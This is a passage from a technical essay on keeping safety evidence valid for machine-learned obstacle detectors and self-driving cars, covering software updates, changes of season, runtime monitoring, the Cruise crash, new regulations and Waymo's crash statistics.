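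They would therefore trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards. They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters try to assure the network itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. In their view, these supporters often underestimate the possible harm and the confidence needed to rule it out. But they accept that both approaches have merit, and that a guard for a self-driving vehicle usually needs some machine learning to perceive its surroundings. For such guards they suggest using different kinds of sensors and models, or dividing the operational design domain into small parts. The guard then needs its own t, which raises the original problem again on a smaller scale.

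One reply is that Bloomfield and Rushby's argument depends on the target. They say that for less critical systems, operating experience and statistical testing can support a plausible case with only modest analysis. The detector's 1% target, or two dangerous failures per million hours, is roughly the level they call modest. Their objection is much stronger against a claim that the detector is a hundred times better than a driver.

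Another reply is that the formula works with any well-founded t, wherever it comes from. Railways license human drivers after training and an exam, even though nobody understands a driver's brain the way an engineer understands a signalling computer. They can do this because they know how thousands of earlier drivers with similar brains and training performed. In principle, a long record of how earlier learned detectors performed could provide a well-founded t in the same way.

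But engineers also need to understand a system to rely on its operating record. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers have to analyse a system to show that its past is a guide to its future. A railway can do some of this analysis for the software around the neural network, but it can't yet inspect the network to establish which features of the past its good record depended on.

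## Reusing the record after the software or the surroundings change

Suppose the 500 trains have run for three years and met 1,500 obstacles. Engineers released a new version of the detector every six months, so the current version has met only about 250 of them. The railway also fitted new cameras to some trains and started running on another line. Most of the record therefore comes from an earlier detector or a different setting, and someone has to decide how much of it still counts as evidence.

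### Does any change void the record?

Chambers, a systems engineer who joined the mailing-list debate about the RAND study, thinks any edit to the code, or to a single setting inside a network, invalidates a safety claim based on past operation. His example is the Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019, when one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the internet.

He is right that the railway can't simply add the old version's hours to the new one's, because the failure-free rule assumes a single unchanged system. The outage shows that a tiny change can be disastrous, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often that happens. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) call it "too Draconian" to reject all evidence from a slightly different system. They argue that small changes rarely ruin reliability, so the old evidence is still relevant, only a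 little less so. The main difficulty is working out how much to discount it.

Chambers's rule also doesn't account for what the change affects. As before, the overall miss rate depends on how often each situation occurs, P(x), and how often the detector misses an obstacle in that situation, q(x). A long record contains information about both. Retraining the network changes q(x), but it doesn't change how often fog or trespassers occur. Moving the same detector to another line changes P(x) and may barely change q(x).

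The example detector from the section on non-deterministic systems misses 0.2% of obstacles in clear weather, 5% in fog and 30% in snow, or 0.93% overall on its home line. On a mountain line with 80% clear weather, 15% fog and 5% snow, it would miss 2.41%. The railway can calculate this rate before the first train runs there, but the result is valid only if mountain fog looks like the fog at home.

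### What to retest after each kind of change

| Change | What to retest | What may still count |
|---|---|---|
| Local fix in ordinary code | The repaired fault and every function the new code can affect | Nearly the whole record, if the network is untouched and gives the same outputs on old recordings |
| Retrained network | Everything the detector does, including what it used to do well | How often each situation occurs, and recordings that engineers kept out of training |
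| New camera | Detection in every class of situation | How often each situation occurs |
| New city or line | Situations the old lines didn't have, and a sample of familiar ones | Miss rates in familiar situations |
| New season | Weather and light that were rare in the record | Miss rates in familiar situations, and earlier years' results from the same season |

Engineers use change impact analysis, which traces what an update could affect, to decide which row applies. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes this step, followed by retesting in simulation and in chosen scenarios. It applies the framework to an end-to-end system from the British company Wayve, in which learned software handles the whole task from sensor data to driving. Impact analysis helps less with such a system, because engineers can't confine the effect of a changed weight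 to one function.

Camera recordings are probably the most valuable record to keep. If the railway stored the images from all 1,500 encounters and never used them for training, engineers could test a retrained detector on them overnight. If the detector missed nothing, they could exclude a miss rate above 0.2% with 95% confidence, without waiting another three years. However, the recordings leave out any obstacle that nobody noticed, and they are much less useful after a change of camera.

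A change to the train can also spoil the record. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, study safety shields, which override a learned controller's unsafe commands. A shield relies on assumptions about the vehicle, such as its braking distance:

braking distance = mass × speed² ÷ (2 × braking force)

If new equipment makes a train 10% heavier, its stopping distance from 100 km/h grows from about 480 to about 530 metres. A detector that reliably finds people at 500 metres would then find them too late, even though its software and the line haven't changed. Engineers can recalculate the shield directly from the new mass, but Stolz and colleagues can only retrain the learned controller and check its behaviour against thresholds, such as one for how often it reaches its goal.

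### "No worse than the existing system"

Engineers usually change a system to improve it, so they may be able to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old. Regulators already use informal versions of this argument. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

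Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turned the argument into a belief with a stated confidence:

probability that the new failure rate ≤ the old failure rate = φ

The belief that the new version is no worse than the old one is weak on its own. Suppose an assessor knows that the old detector misses exactly 0.1% of obstacles and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new detector's expected miss rate is 10.1%, because there remains a 10% chance that it is worse, and it could then miss every obstacle.

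Testing quickly lowers the new detector's worst-case expected rate. If the assessor is instead 99% sure that the old detector's rate is at most 0.1%, the worst-case expected rate for the new one starts at 11%, then falls to 0.5% after 10 clean tests and to 0.104% after 1,000. It can't fall below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that either detector was better than that.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse can still be too optimistic if they use their beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. In one of their examples, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million after 100,000 clean tests, whereas the worst case is 26 in a million. The worst case assumes that if the old system was very bad, the new one is only moderately bad. This is still an improvement, but a clean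 record takes longer to rule out a moderately bad system than a very bad one.

### Where the confidence comes from

For a bug fix, Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often similar fixes have made similar systems worse. They would allow a higher φ for an added monitor that can independently stop the train, since it should only remove failures. The same reasoning applies to a change of surroundings if engineers can show that the new setting has fewer of the situations that cause trouble. Littlewood and colleagues show that such beliefs can be wrong, citing the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed that conditions there would be no worse.

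It is harder to justify a value of φ for a retrained network. The railway could use its own release history, but even if each of its last 20 releases was no worse than its predecessor, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of such releases are no worse. Supporting a φ of 95% this way would take 59 releases in a row that were no worse than their predecessors, or nearly 30 years at two releases a year.

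### How a small doubt limits the old record

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that each version of the detector misses at most 0.1% of obstacles, and 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. The target is a miss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The old version has had *a* clean encounters and the new one *b*. For beliefs like these, Salako and colleagues derived the lowest possible confidence:

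confidence = G ÷ (G + B + D)

- G = (φ + t − 1)(1 − e)ᵃ⁺ᵇ, where both versions are good.
- B = (φ − t)(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ, where both versions just miss the target.
- D = (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ, where the old version is perfect and the new one just misses the target.

As in the previous section, t is the prior confidence (0.9), e the stricter rate (0.1%) and p the target (1%). A long record from the old version makes B very small but does not change D, because a perfect old version would have produced the same record.

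| Clean encounters with the old version | Clean encounters needed with the new one | Time for 500 trains |
|---|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 83 | 61 days |
| 200 | 49 | 36 days |
| 500 | 69 | 50 days |
| 1,000 | 123 | 90 days |

The first 200 old encounters save the railway almost a month. After that, more clean encounters by the old version make things worse. Each one counts slightly against an old version that misses 0.1% of obstacles, but not against a perfect one. After 1,000 of them, and before the new version has met any obstacles, the sceptic's probability for case D, in which a perfect old version has a bad successor, has risen from 5% to about 14%. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this case, but nothing the assessor stated rules it out, so the assessor needs to find evidence that does.

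Doubt about whether a car's updated software is as safe as the old version can add millions of miles of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that an updated version is no worse, the update needs no further driving. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the original car needed, partly because the assessor has no separate prior confidence in the new version.

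The problem is avoided if there is a stronger belief, that the new version is probably no worse however safe the old one was. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calls this unconditional improvement. An independent monitor that can only apply the brakes is a good example, because it should help a bad detector and do no harm to a perfect one. In the paper's example, confidence in the new version then keeps rising as the old record grows, up to a limit. With φ at 95%, a long enough old record brings confidence close to 95% before the new version has met any obstacles.

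Engineers will seldom be able to reuse the record after retraining a network. They may retrain it to make the ride smoother, for example, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that better performance doesn't imply better safety. Because the choice of belief matters so much, people may be tempted to pick whichever belief gives the best answer, a practice Salako and colleagues call unethical and dangerous.

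### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the argument to a self-driving car whose software stays the same while the season changes. Their assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios, and starts with three beliefs:

- With 80% confidence, the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios.
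- With 80% confidence, the same is true in summer.
- With 90% confidence, summer is no worse than winter.

The reported confidence is 0.844 after 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, after which the gain levels off. The 1,000 winter scenarios can replace an estimated 120 summer ones, so each old winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new summer one.

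They describe these results as guaranteed lower bounds, but the stated beliefs allow lower values. Without winter evidence, the single-system formula from the previous section gives 0.827 instead of 0.844. With the 1,000 winter scenarios, the 2021 formula gives 0.847 instead of 0.899. By these formulas, the winter record replaces about 163 summer scenarios, a little more than they estimate. But reaching 95% confidence would still take about 1,570 clean summer scenarios, compared with 1,730 without the winter record.

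The third belief is the weakest part of the example. It relies on adverse conditions making up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones, but nobody calculated the 90% from those shares. Conditions that are hard for people may also differ from those that are hard for the network. A network trained mostly on winter images might do worse in strong sunlight and among summer crowds. A railway also couldn't use this argument in autumn, when it would have to claim that winter is no worse than summer.

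The study leaves software changes to future work, so a railway can't rely on it for a retrained detector.

### Better on average, worse in particular cases

Retraining can make a network better overall and still break things it used to do well. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. A positive flip is the reverse. As shares of all encounters:

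new miss rate = old miss rate + negative flips − positive flips

An update's net effect can hide many cases that the update breaks. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same net effect, one of which breaks 1 case in 10 and the other 3 in 10.

*ContinualDrive* (2026) updated a learned driving planner to handle one group of scenarios, then tested it on others. On average, an update changed the outcome in 26 to 29% of the other scenarios, while the success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. For example, if 28% of outcomes change and the success rate falls by 2 points, 15% of scenarios get worse and 13% get better. After such an update, the old planner's operating record would be a poor guide to how the new one handles any particular scenario.

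The same experiments also give reason to be cautious about replaying recordings. Right after the updates, the planner's predicted paths seemed to match recorded drives better, by about 1.1 metres on average, though this gain could have been chance. But when the planner controlled a simulated car, its driving score was clearly worse than before the updates. As with silent running, this is less of a problem for an obstacle detector on a train.

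Training for longer on the same task can also make a model worse. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model trained by trial and error in simulation did best after two rounds. With more rounds, its success rate dropped from 55% to 45%, which the researchers attribute to the model losing scene understanding it had learned earlier.

According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when engineers add new categories to an image classifier, and even answers that were confident and correct can become wrong. A railway that trains its detector to recognise fallen trees should therefore check that the detector still recognises people.

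*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) recommends measuring, for each update, the share of old successes that the new version keeps and the share of its errors that the old version also made. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 test obstacles and the new one misses 80, of which 50 are new misses. The new version keeps 99.5% of the old successes, but only 37.5% of its errors are old ones, so most of its misses are in situations where drivers and engineers had learned to trust the detector.

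### Catching regressions before they reach the fleet

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers rerun on every version. They should compare the results case by case and look into every negative flip, especially any that involves a person on the track.

Running only the tests that seem relevant to an update saves time, and *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) covers how to select and order them. This is risky for a retrained network, because nobody knows in advance which test results will change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports in its title that researchers found no general warning sign for language models. Detectors may be more predictable, but a railway doesn't have to rely on that, because rerunning all 10,000 recorded encounters takes little computing.

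The next safeguard is staged release, in which a few vehicles get the update first. Chambers's Cloudflare example is a better argument for this than for discarding the record, since a bad rule can only take down the servers that have received it. On the railway, staged release works well for detecting an increase in false alarms. If 25 trains get a version that brakes needlessly once per 1,000 hours instead of once per 10,000, they will have about ten false alarms in the first month instead of one.

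It works badly for missed obstacles. Those 25 trains meet only about 25 obstacles a year, so if the miss rate rose from 1% to 5%, the first miss would take nearly ten months on average. The railway would do better to run the new version on all 500 trains while the old one stays in control. The fleet would meet about 42 obstacles a month, and at a 5% miss rate the new version would miss about two of them. Both versions receive the same images, so staff can find many of these misses by reviewing the cases where the two disagree.

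The number of encounters also limits how often the railway can update the detector. In the earlier example, a new version needed between 49 and 123 clean encounters, depending on the old record. At 42 encounters a month, a railway that released a new version every month would replace each one before finishing its assessment.

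## Keeping the safety case up to date in service

A safety case can go out of date even if nobody changes the detector. More people may start crossing the line on foot, or a new timetable may put more trains out at dusk. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a talk based on his 2015 paper with Denney and Pai, Habli lists what a safety argument depends on, including the design, the environment, the known hazards and the estimated risks, all of which often change. He shows pages from a Boeing 757 checklist as printed, then with the pilots' own notes added. An assessor who read only the printed version would learn little about how the pilots work.

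### Linking claims to measurements

In a dynamic safety case, engineers link each important claim to an assumption it depends on, something they can measure, a threshold, and an action to take if the measurement crosses it. Habli describes a cycle of four steps:

1. Engineers identify the main doubts left in the argument and choose measurable quantities that would show whether the doubts are justified.
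2. They monitor those quantities in service.
3. They check the data against the thresholds and update their confidence in the claims.
4. They respond by changing the system, the argument or both, following rules they wrote in advance where possible.

Habli gives two sample rules. The first applies to a claim that assumes fewer than 200 people a day use a level crossing. Once the count reaches 200, software removes the parts of the argument that rely on this assumption. Under the second rule, the software assigns an engineer an urgent task to recheck the evidence when confidence in a claim falls too low. Both rules act only on the safety argument, so a railway also needs rules that change the service, for example by slowing trains.

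In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) choose what to measure by asking what could prove each claim in the safety argument wrong, then looking for a way to detect it. This makes it easier to justify that the monitoring is sufficient, though the method still depends on somebody thinking of the right challenge to each claim.

Practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still scarce, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work beside people.

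### Practical drift

An indicator in the 2015 scheme could show that a claim had failed, but not how much the risk had grown. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) therefore presents a framework for civil aviation that connects the measurements to a model of how accidents happen. Each safeguard in the model has a probability of working, and engineers recalculate the accident risk as those probabilities change.

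Denney and Pai mainly want to catch practical drift, in which staff gradually relax safety margins to improve performance. If nothing bad happens, the system seems as safe as before, even though its real risk has risen above the level the regulator approved. They compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit.

Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position on the runway. One safeguard disengages the network when it can't be trusted. In development, the safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. To clear the runway sooner, the operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard disengages the network. The safeguard now fails the original requirement in 4 of 10 operations. Adding these 10 operations to the development tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%.

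The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, which is still in the same official risk category. The operator then delays emergency braking too, and the estimate reaches 24 per 100,000. The risk is now 15 times the baseline, even though no aircraft need have left the runway. (The numbers are invented, and the starting risk is already above the target of one in a million used elsewhere in the paper, so the fifteenfold rise is more informative than the comparison with the target.)

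The example also shows how old evidence can hide a change. The safeguard worked in only six of the ten new operations (60%), but the combined figure barely changed because three-quarters of the data came from the old arrangement. Ten operations are too few to establish the new rate.

A railway could drift in the same way. Suppose the detector reports people 600 metres ahead, and a train needs 480 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If the railway raises the speed to 110 km/h to recover delays, the stopping distance grows to about 580 metres. The margin shrinks from 120 metres to less than 20, and the railway could run for years before someone was on the track when a train needed the lost margin.

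### A branch for the obstacle detector

Suppose the 500 trains now run without drivers, and the safety case claims that the detector misses at most 1% of obstacles. Each quarter, staff list every obstacle reported by a second sensor, track workers, other trains or the public. They replay the camera recordings to check whether the detector reported each one in time. The indicator is the number of missed detections they find.

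At one obstacle per 5,000 hours, the fleet meets about 125 obstacles a quarter, so a detector that just meets the target should miss 1.25 of them on average. The railway could set three thresholds:

| Misses in a quarter | Chance if the miss rate is 1% | Chance if it is 5% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 13% | 95% | Restrict speed where the misses happened |
| 4 or more | 4% | 87% | Put supervisors back in the cabs |
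| 6 or more | 0.2% | 59% | Withdraw the detector and have people drive |

The lowest threshold would often trigger by chance, which is tolerable because a local speed restriction causes little disruption. The restriction is also the least effective response. A train at 50 km/h can stop in about 120 metres, so it can avoid a person whom the detector detects late. If the detector never detects the person, a lower speed only makes the impact less severe.

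A supervisor can help in both cases, but the railway has to keep enough drivers who know the routes. Learning a route can take weeks or months, so a railway that dismissed its drivers after the trial couldn't provide supervisors when it needed them.

The branch also needs indicators for its assumptions. If the number of reported obstacles falls from 125 a quarter to 60, for instance, people may have stopped reporting them, and a low number of misses would then mean very little. The railway should also check which software version each train is running. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that when a third party maintains a model, updates can happen outside the system owner's control.

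### Fleet averages and individual vehicles

According to *CUBICS* (2026), most runtime monitors report only whether the system has broken a limit, not how likely a failure is. Popov (2025) calculates that likelihood for a whole fleet and for each vehicle in it in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*. He weights the accident rate in each condition by the share of miles driven in it, as with the detector's overall miss rate.

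Each vehicle uses its own mileage to estimate how often it meets each condition. It estimates the accident rate within each condition from the records of the whole fleet, which has driven much further.

Popov tried the method on invented data for five cars, each driven 100 miles, because the accident databases he checked in the United States, Britain and Germany weren't detailed enough. Every car started with an expected rate of about 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles, which is far too high for a real car but makes the effects easy to see.

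No car had an accident in the first test. With the author's inputs, the expected accident rate fell to 1.9 per 1,000 miles for one car but rose to 2.6 for another, because the second car had driven 45 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition. An estimate based only on the second car's data would have been 3.0.

In the second test, that car had two accidents, one in the most dangerous condition. The car's own estimate for that condition rose by 30%, but the fleet's rose by only 5%. (Popov describes the fleet's estimate as more optimistic, which is true of the worst-case end of the range but not of the average.) A manufacturer that watched only the fleet average could easily miss a problem with one car.

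With separate estimates, a manufacturer could stop only the vehicles at unacceptable risk instead of recalling the whole fleet. An estimate for each line would probably be more useful to a railway, because trains move between lines and fog depends on location. But Popov's method needs a complete prior for every condition, so the earlier objections to convenient priors also apply. It also assumes that vehicles classify their conditions correctly and that learning about one condition reveals nothing about the others.

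### Penalising violations promptly

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want confidence to drop as soon as something goes wrong. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r good observations and s bad ones:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

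uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones. A monitor checks the camera images in groups of ten and records a violation whenever the network misses at least half the cones in an image. If two of the ten images are violations, the group gives a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method combines these values with the existing evidence, then applies a penalty that moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the group's disbelief.

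The penalty has a large effect. In design tests, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%. Adding eight good images and two bad ones to those counts would leave the belief at 95.5%, but the penalty moves a sixth of it to disbelief, which cuts it to about 80%. Later groups without violations slowly raise it again.

Herd and Heinemann depart from exact Bayesian updating because they consider a prompt response more important. The result is useful as an alarm, but the 80% should not be read as the probability that the claim is true. The figure depends on the size of the group, since one violation among ten images moves about 8% of the belief and one among 100 moves about 1%.

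In tests on simulated roadworks, belief fell when the network missed cones, some of them probably hidden behind others, and then gradually recovered. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it provided less data. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, so the monitor could count the misses exactly. A train does not have this information, and finding the misses without it is the hardest part of the job.

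The monitor also counts an image with no cones in it as a success. On a train that records ten images a second, one minute of empty track would produce 600 successes and a belief of 99.7%, even if the detector couldn't recognise a person. A railway should count only encounters with obstacles, so that empty track doesn't change its confidence in the miss rate.

The railway could use a prompt penalty to decide when to slow trains or call back supervisors, but the claim in the safety case needs an estimate with a clear statistical meaning, such as one from conservative Bayesian inference.

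### How monitoring can mislead

When engineers have no correct answers to check a system's outputs against, they can look for signs that it may be wrong. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool called SafeML to compare camera images with the training data. In a simulated convoy, a vehicle stops relying on its traffic-sign reader and switches to a simpler driving mode when an image differs too much from that data.

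Their formula counts an image as unfamiliar if any of its three colour channels fails a test at the 1% level, which would flag 1 to 3% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, a train would get a false warning every three to ten seconds, so it would have to wait for several warnings in a row before acting. Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to error. A photograph of someone in a grey coat on an ordinary afternoon may count as familiar, yet the detector may still miss the person.

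Missing data makes an indicator less likely to detect a problem, without making its readings look worse. If the detector's miss rate rises to 5%, the chance of reaching the four-miss threshold in a quarter is 87% if staff find every miss, but 38% if they find only half. Data may also be missing for a reason connected with the hazard, such as a collision that damages the recorder. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), a set of proposals for the British government, recommends additional ways to detect events because a vehicle's own triggers don't capture them all. A railway could treat a gap in its recordings as itself a breach.

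Thresholds are also easy to relax after a breach, especially if they were badly chosen. Denney and Pai suggest allowing at most two failures of their safeguard in ten operations. But a safeguard that still works 75% of the time, as it did in development, would exceed that limit in 47% of sets of ten operations. Staff who get false alarms that often will reasonably ask for a looser limit, and may then miss a real deterioration.

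A railway can avoid much of this by calculating the false alarm rate before service begins. If it still has to change a threshold later, it should carry out the agreed response first, get an independent assessor to approve the change, and keep reporting results against the old threshold as well. Denney and Pai similarly keep counting failures against the original requirement after the operator has relaxed it.

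The hardest fault to notice is an indicator that doesn't cover the hazard. Habli argues that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually existed but was hard to find or had low priority. This argument fits the Tempe crash, since Uber's operators knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, but it less clearly fits the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco.

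### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, because a stopped car blocks traffic and may be hit again. It would also have improved an indicator such as the time robotaxis spend blocking a lane. Here the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and so chose to pull over, according to the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

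In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Cruise estimated that a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem.

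One event can overturn a safety case without changing the accident rate much, because some claims are about what the system never does. Dragging someone once disproves a claim that the car always stays still when someone may be underneath, whereas missing one obstacle is compatible with a claim that the detector misses at most 1%. A railway should mark such absolute claims in its safety case and set their threshold at one violation.

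The crash also undermined confidence in the company. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown its officials a video that ended before the car pulled over, but Cruise disputed this.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, it admitted in a criminal case to filing a false report. Any safety case that relies on field data assumes that the company reports honestly, so every other claim that depended on Cruise's data became doubtful. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

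### What regulators require

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to provide structured evidence of safety, operate an audited safety management system, fit data recorders, and monitor and report performance in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The draft rules required reports of "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

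These rules emphasize what happens after approval. Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

The rules come as two documents, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. The European Union, Japan and Britain use UN Regulations, while the United States and China take part in the global ones. A country that votes for a global regulation must consider adopting it but is not required to.

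The Straits Times says the rules take effect in January 2027, but ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026. January is more plausible for Regulation 185 because a UN Regulation normally takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies its members.

The EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, have required manufacturers since 2022 to report safety-relevant occurrences after approval. The Commission last consolidated the regulation in March 2026.

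In Britain, Perren and colleagues proposed that manufacturers immediately report any collision that causes injury, and any event showing that the safety case is no longer valid. Other monitoring data would go to the regulator in periodic reports. Perren and colleagues wrote the proposal for pods and shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph, but intended it to extend to other vehicles.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish yearly reports. It also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. The detailed reporting duties depend on further regulations. In 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

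The US federal government relies mainly on crash reports. NHTSA's standing order, first issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025, gives companies five days to report serious crashes and lets them report minor ones monthly. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who jumps clear, the company has no crash to report under this order. California's new rules on system failures could cover such an event if it happened during testing.

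None of these rules covers trains, so a railway would have to agree on its own reporting duties with its regulator. Perren's trigger is the best one to copy, because it applies when an event disproves a claim, even if nobody is hurt. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. A railway with 500 trains running the same software would need such a plan too, since withdrawing the detector could leave all of them without a driver on the same day.

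## What the long operating records of driverless cars and trains show

Waymo has the longest detailed record of any learned driving system. By Waymo's count, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the cars drove more than a third of their miles in the last six months of the record.

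### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo uses the reports NHTSA requires to count the crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher on dense city streets. They also raise the injury figure for human drivers, since about 32% of their injury crashes are not reported to the police.

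These comparisons count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes every 100 miles therefore has the same crash rate as those drivers, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make its rate look twice as high.

Waymo publishes percentages and differences, from which the counts below follow.

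| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The bottom row depends on only three crashes, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this row if it can't obtain the police report in time. Adding three such crashes would lower the reduction to 90%, which is still large.

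The results for single cities are weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would average only about two over the same distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

Waymo's cars improve on human drivers least in front-to-rear crashes. They had 88 such crashes with injuries, nearly half of all their injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404.

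### Checks by other researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

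Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though this difference could be due to chance. Three crashes with cyclists were too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

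In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

The two studies use very different human benchmarks for San Francisco: 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for IIHS and 6.71 for Waymo. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS figure to only 1.87, although the same correction brings its figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost exactly into line with Waymo's. The San Francisco gap probably remains because IIHS used the whole urban area, including the suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive.

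Waymo's choice seems fairer for a robotaxi, but Waymo has fewer injury crashes with either choice. With IIHS's rates and no correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes over Waymo's miles outside Atlanta. Waymo had about 176, or 53% fewer. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police.

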